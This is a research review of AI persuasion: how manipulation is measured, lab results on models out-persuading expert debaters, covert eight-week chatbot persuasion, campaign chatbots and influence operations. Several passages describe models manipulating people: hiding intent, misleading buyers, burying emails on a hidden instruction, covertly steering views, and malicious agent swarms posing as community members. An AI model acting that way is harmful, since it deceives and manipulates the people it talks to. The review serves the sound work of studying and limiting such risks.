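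The study also leaves out several of the worries that started the debate. It tested only single text conversations in which the model itself did the persuading. It did not cover months of conversation with an AI companion, models that write material for propagandists, voice, video, effects on whole groups, or highly personalised attempts to exploit vulnerable people. King (2026) cautions in Google DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

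### Models in place of people

A developer can't recruit 10,000 people every time it changes a model, so a common substitute is a *simulated persuadee*, a second language model that plays the person and reports whether it has changed its mind. Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations with simulated persuadees, and the rate of manipulative cues was more than double the rate with real participants, at 64.5% with explicit steering and 22.3% without. They attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave, so the measured rate depends on which kind of participant the model talks to.

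Simulated people also change their minds differently from real people. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, had 391 British participants read Reddit comments on subjects such as universal basic income, then asked six models to imitate each participant. When given the person's real starting view, five of the six models showed no overall bias in either direction. But the models shifted more often than people did and by smaller amounts, and they could not predict which comments people would find convincing. The simulations failed when the models were not given the real starting views. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) also reports only slight agreement between models' judgements and people's. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and less to novelty and emotion.

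Moore and colleagues found a cruder fault in simulated persuadees by testing them with a "naive" persuader, a program that only repeats that a claim is true or that it is false. This program ranked second of six persuaders against an ordinary simulated persuadee, ahead of four advanced models. In one case, the simulated person's agreement that governments should have the right to censor the internet rose from 3% to 92%, although the program was arguing against that claim. The naive persuader came last when the researchers built a persuadee that explicitly tracks related beliefs and updates them by rule.

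Their improved persuadee also seemed about as human as real participants to an automated judge, but it predicted how particular people would respond only slightly better than ordinary persuadees did. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes several attempts to validate simulations by asking whether people can tell simulated participants from real ones. A simulated voter could pass that test and still change its mind for reasons that wouldn't persuade a real voter.

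### Games, judges and fixed questions

OpenAI's early tests included two games between models. In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist and tries to talk another model into donating money. In MakeMeSay, it tries to get the other model to say a secret codeword without that model noticing the aim. Both games are cheap to run and have clear outcomes, but beating another model at them may have little to do with persuading a person.

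Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran both games and seven other automated tests on the same 15 models. They compared the rankings by *rank correlation*, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average correlation between the eight tests that gave stable results was 0.25. Among the five most capable models, which matter most to regulators, it was 0.00, so on average one test's ranking gave no indication of another's.

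Refusals explain part of this. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of rational persuasion but among the bottom two on all three stable tests of manipulation. It refused every game of MakeMeSay, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused openly, but when asked to argue for a false claim, it corrected the claim 64% of the time. When it argued as asked, it convinced the simulated persuadee in 91% of cases, compared with a median of 63% across all the models. A low score can therefore mean that a model persuades badly or that it can persuade very well but declines to try.

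Counting refusals as zero makes sense if the aim is to describe the product as sold. But a capability threshold is meant to warn of what a model could do if someone got round its refusals, and the zeros make that warning misleading. When Dementaviciute and colleagues recalculated the rankings without open refusals, the average correlation rose only to 0.34. Several of the tests of rational persuasion also tracked general ability closely, which may partly explain the limited agreement between rankings.

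Other tests use an *automated judge*, a model that grades the persuader's text. On one test with published human verdicts, the judge's verdicts matched the human ones 77% of the time. Using a different judge hardly changed the ranking on two tests but changed it noticeably on a third. Even a perfect judge of this kind would measure only whether a text seems persuasive, not whether it persuaded anyone.

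*Static benchmarks* give every model the same fixed prompts and classify the answers. DarkBench, for example, tests for flattery and tactics that keep users talking. This is a reasonable way to measure a model's propensity to manipulate, because the behaviour appears in the text. Akbulut and colleagues argue that it can't measure whether manipulation succeeds, since that requires a person to change their mind.

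### Does a manipulative model manipulate everywhere?

A single propensity test would be most useful if models had a stable tendency to manipulate. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, looked for one in six models, using 13,590 scenarios spread over six simulated environments:

| Environment | How the model can misbehave |
|---|---|
| Bargaining | Overstate how much it values a resource, to get a larger share |
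| Debate | Persuade three simulated jurors of a false claim |
| Village Commons | Keep its tokens while other agents pay into a common pool |
| Sales | Mislead a buyer who asks about a product's faults |
| Committee | Favour a candidate with whom it has a secret connection |
| Inbox Triage | Bury emails that a hidden instruction tells it to suppress |

The researchers ranked the models in each of the first five environments by how much they manipulated when the instructions permitted it. Across the ten pairs of environments, the average rank correlation was 0.055, and four of the correlations were negative. The model that manipulated most in Debate ranked last in Sales.

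With only six models, each of these correlations is very imprecise (the standard error is about 0.45 if the rankings are unrelated). The environments also score different things. An agent in Village Commons scores highly for keeping its tokens, which is selfish but not necessarily manipulative. The Debate score depends on whether the jurors change their minds, so it partly measures efficacy. The environments may therefore disagree partly because they measure different kinds of bad behaviour. Even so, Dementaviciute and colleagues found much the same with other tests and more models, with an average correlation of 0.03 among their three stable manipulation tests.

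Zaman and colleagues also varied the instructions, the rewards and how much the model stood to gain from manipulation. A penalty for lying mattered most in Bargaining, and whether the instructions permitted selfish or manipulative play mattered most in Village Commons. In Debate, Sales and Committee, the difficulty of succeeding honestly mattered more than the penalty or the instructions. A seller with a good product has little reason to mislead, so a test that used only good products would miss the problem. Instructions mattered most in Inbox Triage, as the researchers had predicted. The study did not measure whether the models recognised that they were being tested, which might have changed how they behaved.

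### Topics too dangerous to test on people

To show that a model can recruit people to a terrorist group, an experiment would have to bring someone closer to joining one. Researchers could explain the experiment to participants afterwards but could not be sure of undoing the effect, and a full warning beforehand would spoil the test. In other cases it is less clear whether an experiment would be ethical. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which AI persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories. King writes that Google DeepMind is still working out how to test deeply held personal beliefs ethically, and that it separately tests its safeguards on subjects such as terrorism and child safety.

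Developers therefore have to infer the danger from safer measurements, such as the small changes in belief and sums of money in Google DeepMind's study. These measurements could overstate the risk, because someone who switches funds after a short chat may be far harder to persuade to join a violent movement. They could also understate it, because the harm might come from a very small number of susceptible people. If one person in 10,000 were open to recruitment, a study with 10,101 participants would include about one such person on average.

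Persuading simulated people avoids the ethical problem, which Dementaviciute and colleagues list as an advantage of automated tests. But Pohl and colleagues could check their simulations only because they had real answers on subjects such as basic income and penalty shootouts. Researchers have no such answers for checking a simulated recruit to a terrorist group.

Developers can also test whether a model will attempt the persuasion, as the Attempt-to-Persuade benchmark does. This test needs no human target. A consistent refusal is useful evidence about the model in its current form, but it doesn't show how persuasive the model would be if someone removed its safeguards.

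## How persuasive are current models, and what makes them persuasive?

For several years, experiments comparing language models with human persuaders tended to find them about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven such studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 on a scale called *Hedges' g*, which expresses a difference as a fraction of the usual spread between people's answers. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small difference, and 0.02 was indistinguishable from zero.

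That average describes old models better than recent ones. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and seven of the twelve comparisons tested a single written message, five of them by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The results also varied much more than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues found that the model, format and topic together explained most of that variation, but with only twelve comparisons, the good fit may be partly luck.

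### Voters and policies

Two much larger studies of political conversation appeared in December 2025. In one, published in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for candidates in real elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the American experiment, in which more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. People who initially favoured the other candidate moved most. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

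The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where Brewminate reports an average shift of about ten points. The samples were about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to Scientific American. An experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced a double-digit effect. Perhaps most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump, while few people in Massachusetts had thought much about psychedelics.

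Vargiu and Nai compare these figures with political advertising, which they think shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is loose, because someone can rate a candidate three points higher and still vote for the other one. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, and they had agreed to listen.

In the other study, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues investigated what makes a model persuasive. The study covered 19 models, 707 political issues and more than 91,000 conversations with British adults. The researchers varied the model's size, training and instructions, and compared the resulting shifts in opinion.

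| What differed | Comparison | Extra effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Ten times as much computing power in the main training | 1.6 |
| The developer's later training | GPT-4o as of March 2025, against August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Training for persuasion, open models | With and without a system that picks the most persuasive draft | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, leading commercial models | The same | 0.6 |
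| Instructions | "Give facts and evidence", in effect, against "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |

Bigger models were more persuasive when researchers gave them all the same later training. Size did not reliably predict persuasiveness among commercial models, which different developers had trained in different ways. Grok-3 was probably about ten times the size of GPT-4o, measured by computing power, but it moved opinions by 9.1 points, while the newer of two GPT-4o versions moved them by 11.8. The two versions were thought to be the same size, so the 3.5-point gap between them presumably came from OpenAI's changes to the later training. OpenAI may not have been trying to make the model more persuasive.

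The training for persuasion came in two forms. In the first, models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, which made no significant difference. The second used a *reward model*, a separate model that scores possible replies:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far each participant's opinion had moved.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict that movement from the conversation so far.
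3. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies.
4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

Burtell and Woodside had expected machines to have this advantage, and it helped weak models most. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It helped the commercial models much less. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' drafts may have been too alike for the choice between them to matter.

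The instructions came from research on human persuasion. One was to tell stories, and another was to use *moral reframing*, which means putting the case in terms of the listener's values. The most effective instruction, to use plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral reframing and *deep canvassing*, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences, both did worse than the basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the participant added less than half a point.

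The researchers then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. The model tended to be more persuasive under instructions that produced more claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion across the eight instructions was 0.76, with an uncertainty range of 0.05 to 0.99. Across all the conditions in the three experiments, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

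Making more claims also led to more errors. Overall, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a model combining all the most persuasive features would move opinions by about 16 points, or 26 points among people who initially disagreed. They also estimated that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

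The errors themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model trying to produce 25 factual claims about rail fares in ten minutes probably runs out of accurate ones.

### AI against experts

If persuasion depends on supplying facts quickly, even very skilled people should struggle to keep up with language models. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. They first released this British comparison in June 2026 as *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. Participants weren't told whether they were chatting with a person or a machine.

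The researchers tried hard to make the human side competitive. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | Effect against a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
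|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | Eight hours of research on the topics | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

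The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement of about one point could have been due to chance. The most persuasive of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with the AI's average of 13.9.

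The AI's lead did disappear when its messages were as short and slow as a human's. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers made some of the AI persuaders write at human length and wait about 92 seconds before replying. Their lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

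So the AI was more persuasive because it could say much more, not because it was better at choosing what to say in 55 words. The setting may have exaggerated this advantage, since the human persuaders could not paste in text or type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with prepared paragraphs could also send a lot of information quickly. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, so the result may not apply to persuasion by a friend or a family doctor.

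Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered the follow-up. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

### Is it the number of claims?

Making the AI reply more slowly and briefly cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the 13 human and AI conditions in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. The average number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found no reliable difference in persuasiveness between AI and human persuaders.

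This is good evidence that volume matters, because the researchers assigned the limits on speed and length at random. It is weaker evidence that the claims themselves persuade people, because the limits changed the length of the messages, the delay and the number of claims all at once, and also made the AI seem more human. The results also don't show why extra claims would help. Each one might add a little, or a long list might be more likely to include the one point that a particular person cares about. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims.

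Some of the numbers don't fit the explanation perfectly. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about three to fewer than five. Yet they were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI, which made 12. People may persuade more with each claim than a model does, or they may have other strengths that partly make up for having fewer facts. Later claims also seem to add less than earlier ones. At the 0.3 points per claim found in the *Science* study, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the AI's effect by about 7.5 points, but it fell by only 4.2.

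*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. It reports two experiments with 19,145 people on the US minimum wage and on college tuition fees for illegal immigrants. Some models received only a plain instruction to persuade, and others received the information instruction that had worked best in the *Science* study. The figures below are from the second experiment, in November 2025, and show the increase in the share of people who took the model's side.

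| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

The information instruction seemed to make Claude and Grok more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect. GPT-4.1 had shown a similar drop in the first experiment, so this one is less likely to be chance. Chen and colleagues had a model rate the persuasion strategies in the conversations, and found that using sources and numbers had almost no link to how far people's views moved. Urging people to do something, such as call their state representative, had the strongest link. But a chatbot might well save that suggestion for people who already agree with it, so the link doesn't show that calls to action persuade.

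These studies show that a model that can produce a lot of text quickly has an advantage in persuasion, most likely because it can make more factual claims. They don't show that more facts always make a model more persuasive. GPT-5 may have used too many statistics when people would have responded better to something else.

*Just the Facts* (2026) studied AI conversations meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories and tried to separate facts from other features of the conversation. In one condition, the model had to argue without facts. It still wrote 829 words per conversation and made about seven claims, compared with 33 when it had to give only facts. The instruction to argue without facts also barred the model from reasoning and from offering alternative explanations, so the number of claims was not the only thing that changed.

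### Which models persuade best?

The benchmark's overall ranking was the same on both issues, with Claude first and Grok last. An earlier round in August 2025, with older models, also put Claude first. The margins of error overlap in the combined figures, so the order of the middle two models means little. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and describe Opus 4.6 as consistently the best performer in their first three experiments. Their last experiment ended in May 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since.

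Every model in the benchmark was more persuasive than a human campaign advertisement. On tuition fees, the August models raised support by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbots had an advantage because they typically had seven turns and more than 600 words to make their case. The comparison is still the relevant one for a campaign deciding what to buy, provided voters would sit through the chat.

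The ranking may not hold for other kinds of persuasion. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* found no significant difference between five models that steered shoppers towards sponsored books. When the models had to hide what they were doing, their success rates ranged from 29% to 51%, but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

Newer models may also make more claims without being asked. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports about 2.0 checkable claims per message from a newer model, compared with 0.7 in the *Science* study, which used the same persuasion prompt. The difference in models is the obvious explanation, though nobody has tested the two side by side.

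### Getting people to act

Facts seem to matter less when the aim is to get someone to act. In their petition experiments, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found no link between changing people's attitudes and getting them to sign. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The eight petitions covered causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, and signing also meant agreeing to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

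Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Even the worst strategy for getting signatures had a large effect, so the choice of strategy mattered less than getting someone to have the conversation.

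One reason for the difference is that attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Someone who has opposed nuclear weapons for thirty years has little to learn from ten more facts about warheads, and may just need someone to ask her to sign.

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured how much persuasion changed charitable giving. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1 to divide, neither effect was detectable.

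This result is consistent with the petition study. The researchers told the AI to use facts, but those facts were about what a donation would achieve, which gives a sympathetic person a reason to act now. The researchers tried no other strategy, so another might have raised more. The canvassers were also typing to strangers, and they might do better in person.

### What a limit would remove

A developer could make its model less persuasive by making its replies slower and shorter, since that brought the AI down to the debaters' level. But participants who talked to the restricted AI also gave ratings about 12 points lower, on a 100-point scale, for how much they had learned. The developer would have to restrict replies for everyone, including someone who wants a full answer straight away about the side effects of a new prescription, or else work out which conversations are persuasion. A question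 about immigration policy could lead to persuasion or just be a request for information.

Limiting length alone might not achieve much. In *Just the Facts*, a model that had to be concise had the shortest conversations, but it made more claims per word.

Better accuracy would be worth having for its own sake, especially as participants in the British experiments could hardly tell true claims from false ones. But it probably wouldn't make models much less persuasive, because made-up facts added no persuasive power when researchers tested them. David Rand, a senior author of both December 2025 studies, also warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

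Training a model specifically to persuade is easier to single out. Few ordinary users would miss a system that drafts a dozen replies and sends the one most likely to change their mind. Such training also needs thousands of conversations with a record of how far each person's opinion moved, which is unusual data. The UK AI Security Institute withholds most of the transcripts from the expert comparison, partly because someone could use them to train such a system. Restricting this training would mainly stop people from turning small, freely available models into strong persuaders. It would do little about the leading commercial models, which gained only 0.6 points from the technique and were already very persuasive without it.

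## How much influence do models have outside experiments?

The people in these experiments had agreed to sit through a conversation, usually for pay, but voters haven't. They can delete a text message from a campaign, and someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe probably doesn't want its views on tariffs. A model could therefore out-argue champion debaters in a study and still change very few voters' minds.

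### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people in the course of ordinary use. He registered his plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards, and assigned 3,160 people at random to three groups:

- One group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them.
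- Another used an unmodified chatbot.
- The last used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the standard deviation (the usual spread of answers) were 30 points on a 100-point scale, these effects would be about 1 and 11 points. On a yes-or-no version of the policy question, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points. If the groups were about equal in size, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.034, but not one of 0.36.

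Barnes had feared that an assistant would shape its users' opinions because it would spend so much time with them. Kalla's result is direct evidence against that fear, at least over two months. But the average effect may have been small either because the chatbot argued with nearly everyone and barely moved them, or because the policy seldom came up. If only one participant in ten ever raised it, and those people moved by 0.34 standard deviations, the average for the whole group would also be 0.034. Either way, the chatbot would be a poor tool for changing a country's opinion of that policy. The explanation matters for predicting other cases, though, because during a war or a banking crisis people might ask their chatbots about the same subject every day.

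Persuasion is also harder when a model has to hide its intent. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 40.7% of shoppers chose a sponsored book when the model had to conceal its intent, compared with 55.5% when the researchers warned them that it would promote some products. Still, 40.7% is twice the rate expected by chance. Those shoppers had come to choose a book, so the subject was certain to come up.

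Kalla tested only one policy, and the chatbot always argued against the person's existing view. An assistant that reinforced existing views, or that gave people their first opinion on an unfamiliar issue, might have more influence. The open conversation also came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade.

Even a one-point effect could matter if a company applied it to all its users. If an assistant with 50 million adult users in one country moved them by one percentage point, 500,000 people's answers would change. To change as many through open conversations with a 21-point effect, a campaign would need about 2.4 million people to take part. Only the company that runs the assistant, or someone who had tampered with it, could persuade people covertly on that scale, so a usage policy for customers would not prevent it.

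Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

### Effect times audience

Total influence is the average effect of a conversation multiplied by the number of people who have one. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) starts from the political scientist John Zaller's point that a voter must receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. Most experiments on language models measure only acceptance, because the researchers arrange for everyone to receive the message.

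Suppose a campaign texts a million voters, 1% of them reply and talk to its chatbot, and the chatbot changes the minds of 5% of those, or 500 people. Doubling either the chatbot's persuasiveness or the number of replies would raise that to 1,000. But the number of replies has far more room to grow. A chatbot that persuaded everyone it talked to would change only 10,000 minds, whereas the original chatbot would change 50,000 if everyone replied. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, who ran the comparison with elite debaters, cite a paper whose title states this conclusion: *For digital mass persuasion, exposure matters more than persuasiveness*.

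The multiplication gives only a rough estimate, because people who reply to a campaign may differ from people who take part in studies. Those who reply might already support the candidate, or be bored and want to argue. When Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, the paid participants in their experiments seemed more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people who had clicked on an advertisement.

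### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with 10,417 people in total, using Claude models from 2024 and early 2025, and found the chatbots about as persuasive as videos made by people. In the first experiment, the chatbot and a teacher's three-minute video each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points of that remained a month later. The researchers also estimated the cost of each method.

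They then tried to recruit people to talk to a chatbot outside a survey. One set of advertisements on Meta's social networks just invited people to chat, and another offered them $1. They also estimated the price of conversations on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The cost per persuaded voter is the price of a conversation divided by its lasting effect, which is $3.68 divided by 0.05, or about $74.

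| Method | Price of one view or conversation | Lasting effect assumed (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid invitation on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, $1 reward on Meta | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

These figures seem to favour the chatbot because they assume that only the video is less persuasive outside a study. Chen and colleagues reasoned that people pay less attention to a real advertisement than to a video in a study, so they cut the video's effect to 1% of its measured size but left the chatbot's at 100%. The 1% was the lowest guess from 12 academics and campaign professionals, whose median guess was 14%. At 14%, the YouTube advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, a tenth of what the chatbot costs. If conversations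 that began with a Meta advertisement also had only 14% of the effect measured in the study, the chatbot would cost more than $500 per persuaded voter.

Newer models would make the chatbot compare more favorably, since they have been more persuasive than campaign advertisements in later experiments. But we can't tell which method is cheaper without knowing how much of each effect remains outside a study. A "persuaded voter" here is also only someone who answers a policy question differently, and who may still vote the same way.

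Chen and colleagues thought chatbots would be harder to scale than advertisements. When they offered the $1 reward, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them, or about 0.9%, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. That is more than the 21,000 they expected from a month of YouTube advertising, and it would cost only about $4 million at the trial's prices. But the rate and the price probably wouldn't hold, because the advertisements came from a university, which people may trust more than a campaign, and the easiest people to recruit would run out.

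### Campaigns in the 2026 midterms

Some American campaigns used chatbots to text voters in the 2026 midterm elections. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Vector Political, a Democratic firm, sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, which led to about 400 conversations.

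If each conversation had a lasting effect of 5 points, Vector's conversations would have changed about 1,750 minds, or one for every 1,700 texts, and Parsi's would have changed about 20. At Vector's rate, one text would be roughly as effective as one view of a YouTube advertisement under Chen and colleagues' most pessimistic assumption.

Some conversations may last much longer than the average. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, told CBS News that 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay for at least an hour, far longer than the chats in most experiments. One woman told the chatbot about coming to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never shared with anyone. Conversations like that could have larger effects, or they could mostly attract people who are lonely or already sympathetic.

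Campaigns also use the chatbots to find out what voters think. Convos.ai, which supplies them, scores each person from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to volunteer). Parsi telephoned many of the people who disagreed with him. Such information could help a campaign even if the chatbot persuaded nobody, because human callers would know which voters to focus on.

AI-made advertisements reached many more people. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that spending on them rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). A programmer in Dallas told NHPR that all he remembered about one advertisement was thinking it was "so clearly fake".

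The defeats don't show that the advertisements failed, because many polls had predicted the Democrats' landslide, and a Republican who lost by six points might otherwise have lost by seven. Many of the advertisements also used AI to alter photographs or create absurd scenes, such as Democrats hiding in a Trojan horse, so they are better evidence about fake images than about a language model's ability to argue.

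### What covert operations have achieved

Influence operations also need an audience, and they have to find one without revealing who runs them. Models already do some of the coding and editing for these operations, but that doesn't bring in readers.

According to CNA, OpenAI reported in early October on a campaign linked to Iran that had published about 100 articles under fake writers' names since July 2025. That is about seven a month, which one part-time writer could manage, so AI doesn't seem to have produced an unusually large amount of text in this case. Most of the articles were about US-Iran relations, and they appeared more often after the two countries went to war in February.

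Doppelgänger, a long-running operation backed by the Russian state, posted far more. The security firm Alethea found that in early October it was targeting American, Israeli and French elections at once. It used more than 50 fake accounts and 150,000 posts on X, with over 1,000 automated accounts boosting them.

Those numbers measure output, not how many people read it. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, studied three China-linked groups of accounts that were active on X before the midterms. Most of the attention they drew came from within their own circles. Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies communication at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that most small operations probably don't get past this stage. They can have more impact if an influencer or politician shares their material. A repost of one of the Iranian articles by someone with two million followers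 would probably matter more than another hundred articles.

The known cases may also be unrepresentative, because the most successful operation might not have been found. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore suggests that some attempts may have gone unnoticed and that officials may have quietly stopped others. A developer can see what an operator asks its model to write but may not know how many people read the result.

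In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. Votes may be the wrong thing to measure, because an election result wouldn't show a slow loss of trust in institutions. Ahmed worries more about fakes causing this loss, partly by making it easier to dismiss real evidence as invented.

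### Reading the missing effect

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these bottlenecks to limit both good and bad uses. For example, many smokers will not answer messages from a health service's chatbot that tries to persuade them to quit.

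In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) goes further. He argues that if every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use a superhuman persuader, we should be able to see its effects, but there is no evidence of them.

If Vector's chatbots changed 1,750 minds, no election result would reveal it, even if the models were exactly as persuasive as they are in experiments. The lack of a visible effect is therefore good evidence that campaigns and propagandists haven't found large audiences for their chatbots, but much weaker evidence about how much influence the chatbots would have if they did.

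Models might also learn to get attention. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that today's systems probably don't out-persuade professionals in the real world. But his definition of persuasion includes building relationships and capturing attention, which debating experiments don't test, and his examples of peak human ability include Donald Trump's television appearances and tweets. Under this definition, the shortage of listeners is partly a limit on current models' abilities, which later models might overcome.

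### Could swarms find an audience?

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, warns of groups of AI agents that work together and imitate the way people behave in online communities. David Rand, who helped run some of the largest persuasion experiments, is a co-author.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which concerns Africa, defines a swarm as a group of agents that keep partly persistent identities or roles, share information, adapt to the responses they get, and pursue a common influence goal with some independence. Ordinary botnets don't meet this definition because they are just automated accounts. Fake personas that coordinate their posts don't meet it either if people still direct most of what they do.

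A swarm of agents could get round the problem that people don't volunteer for persuasion. For example, a mother might never open a chat with a political campaign, but still read what a dozen regulars say about a proposed school tax in an online group for parents at her child's school. If ten of those regulars are agents that have spent months discussing packed lunches and lost coats, she has received the campaign's message, apparently from people like her. She may also think that most local parents agree with it, even if no single comment persuaded her.

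The agents would still have to get into the group and win the regulars' trust, which the accounts Graphika studied apparently failed to do on X. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* says the components of fully autonomous swarms, such as memory, adaptive planning and consistent personas, are already emerging, but wide use of such swarms remains unproven. Schroeder and colleagues themselves say the eventual impact is uncertain. An experiment on a real community could measure it, but would mean deceiving people who hadn't agreed to take part.

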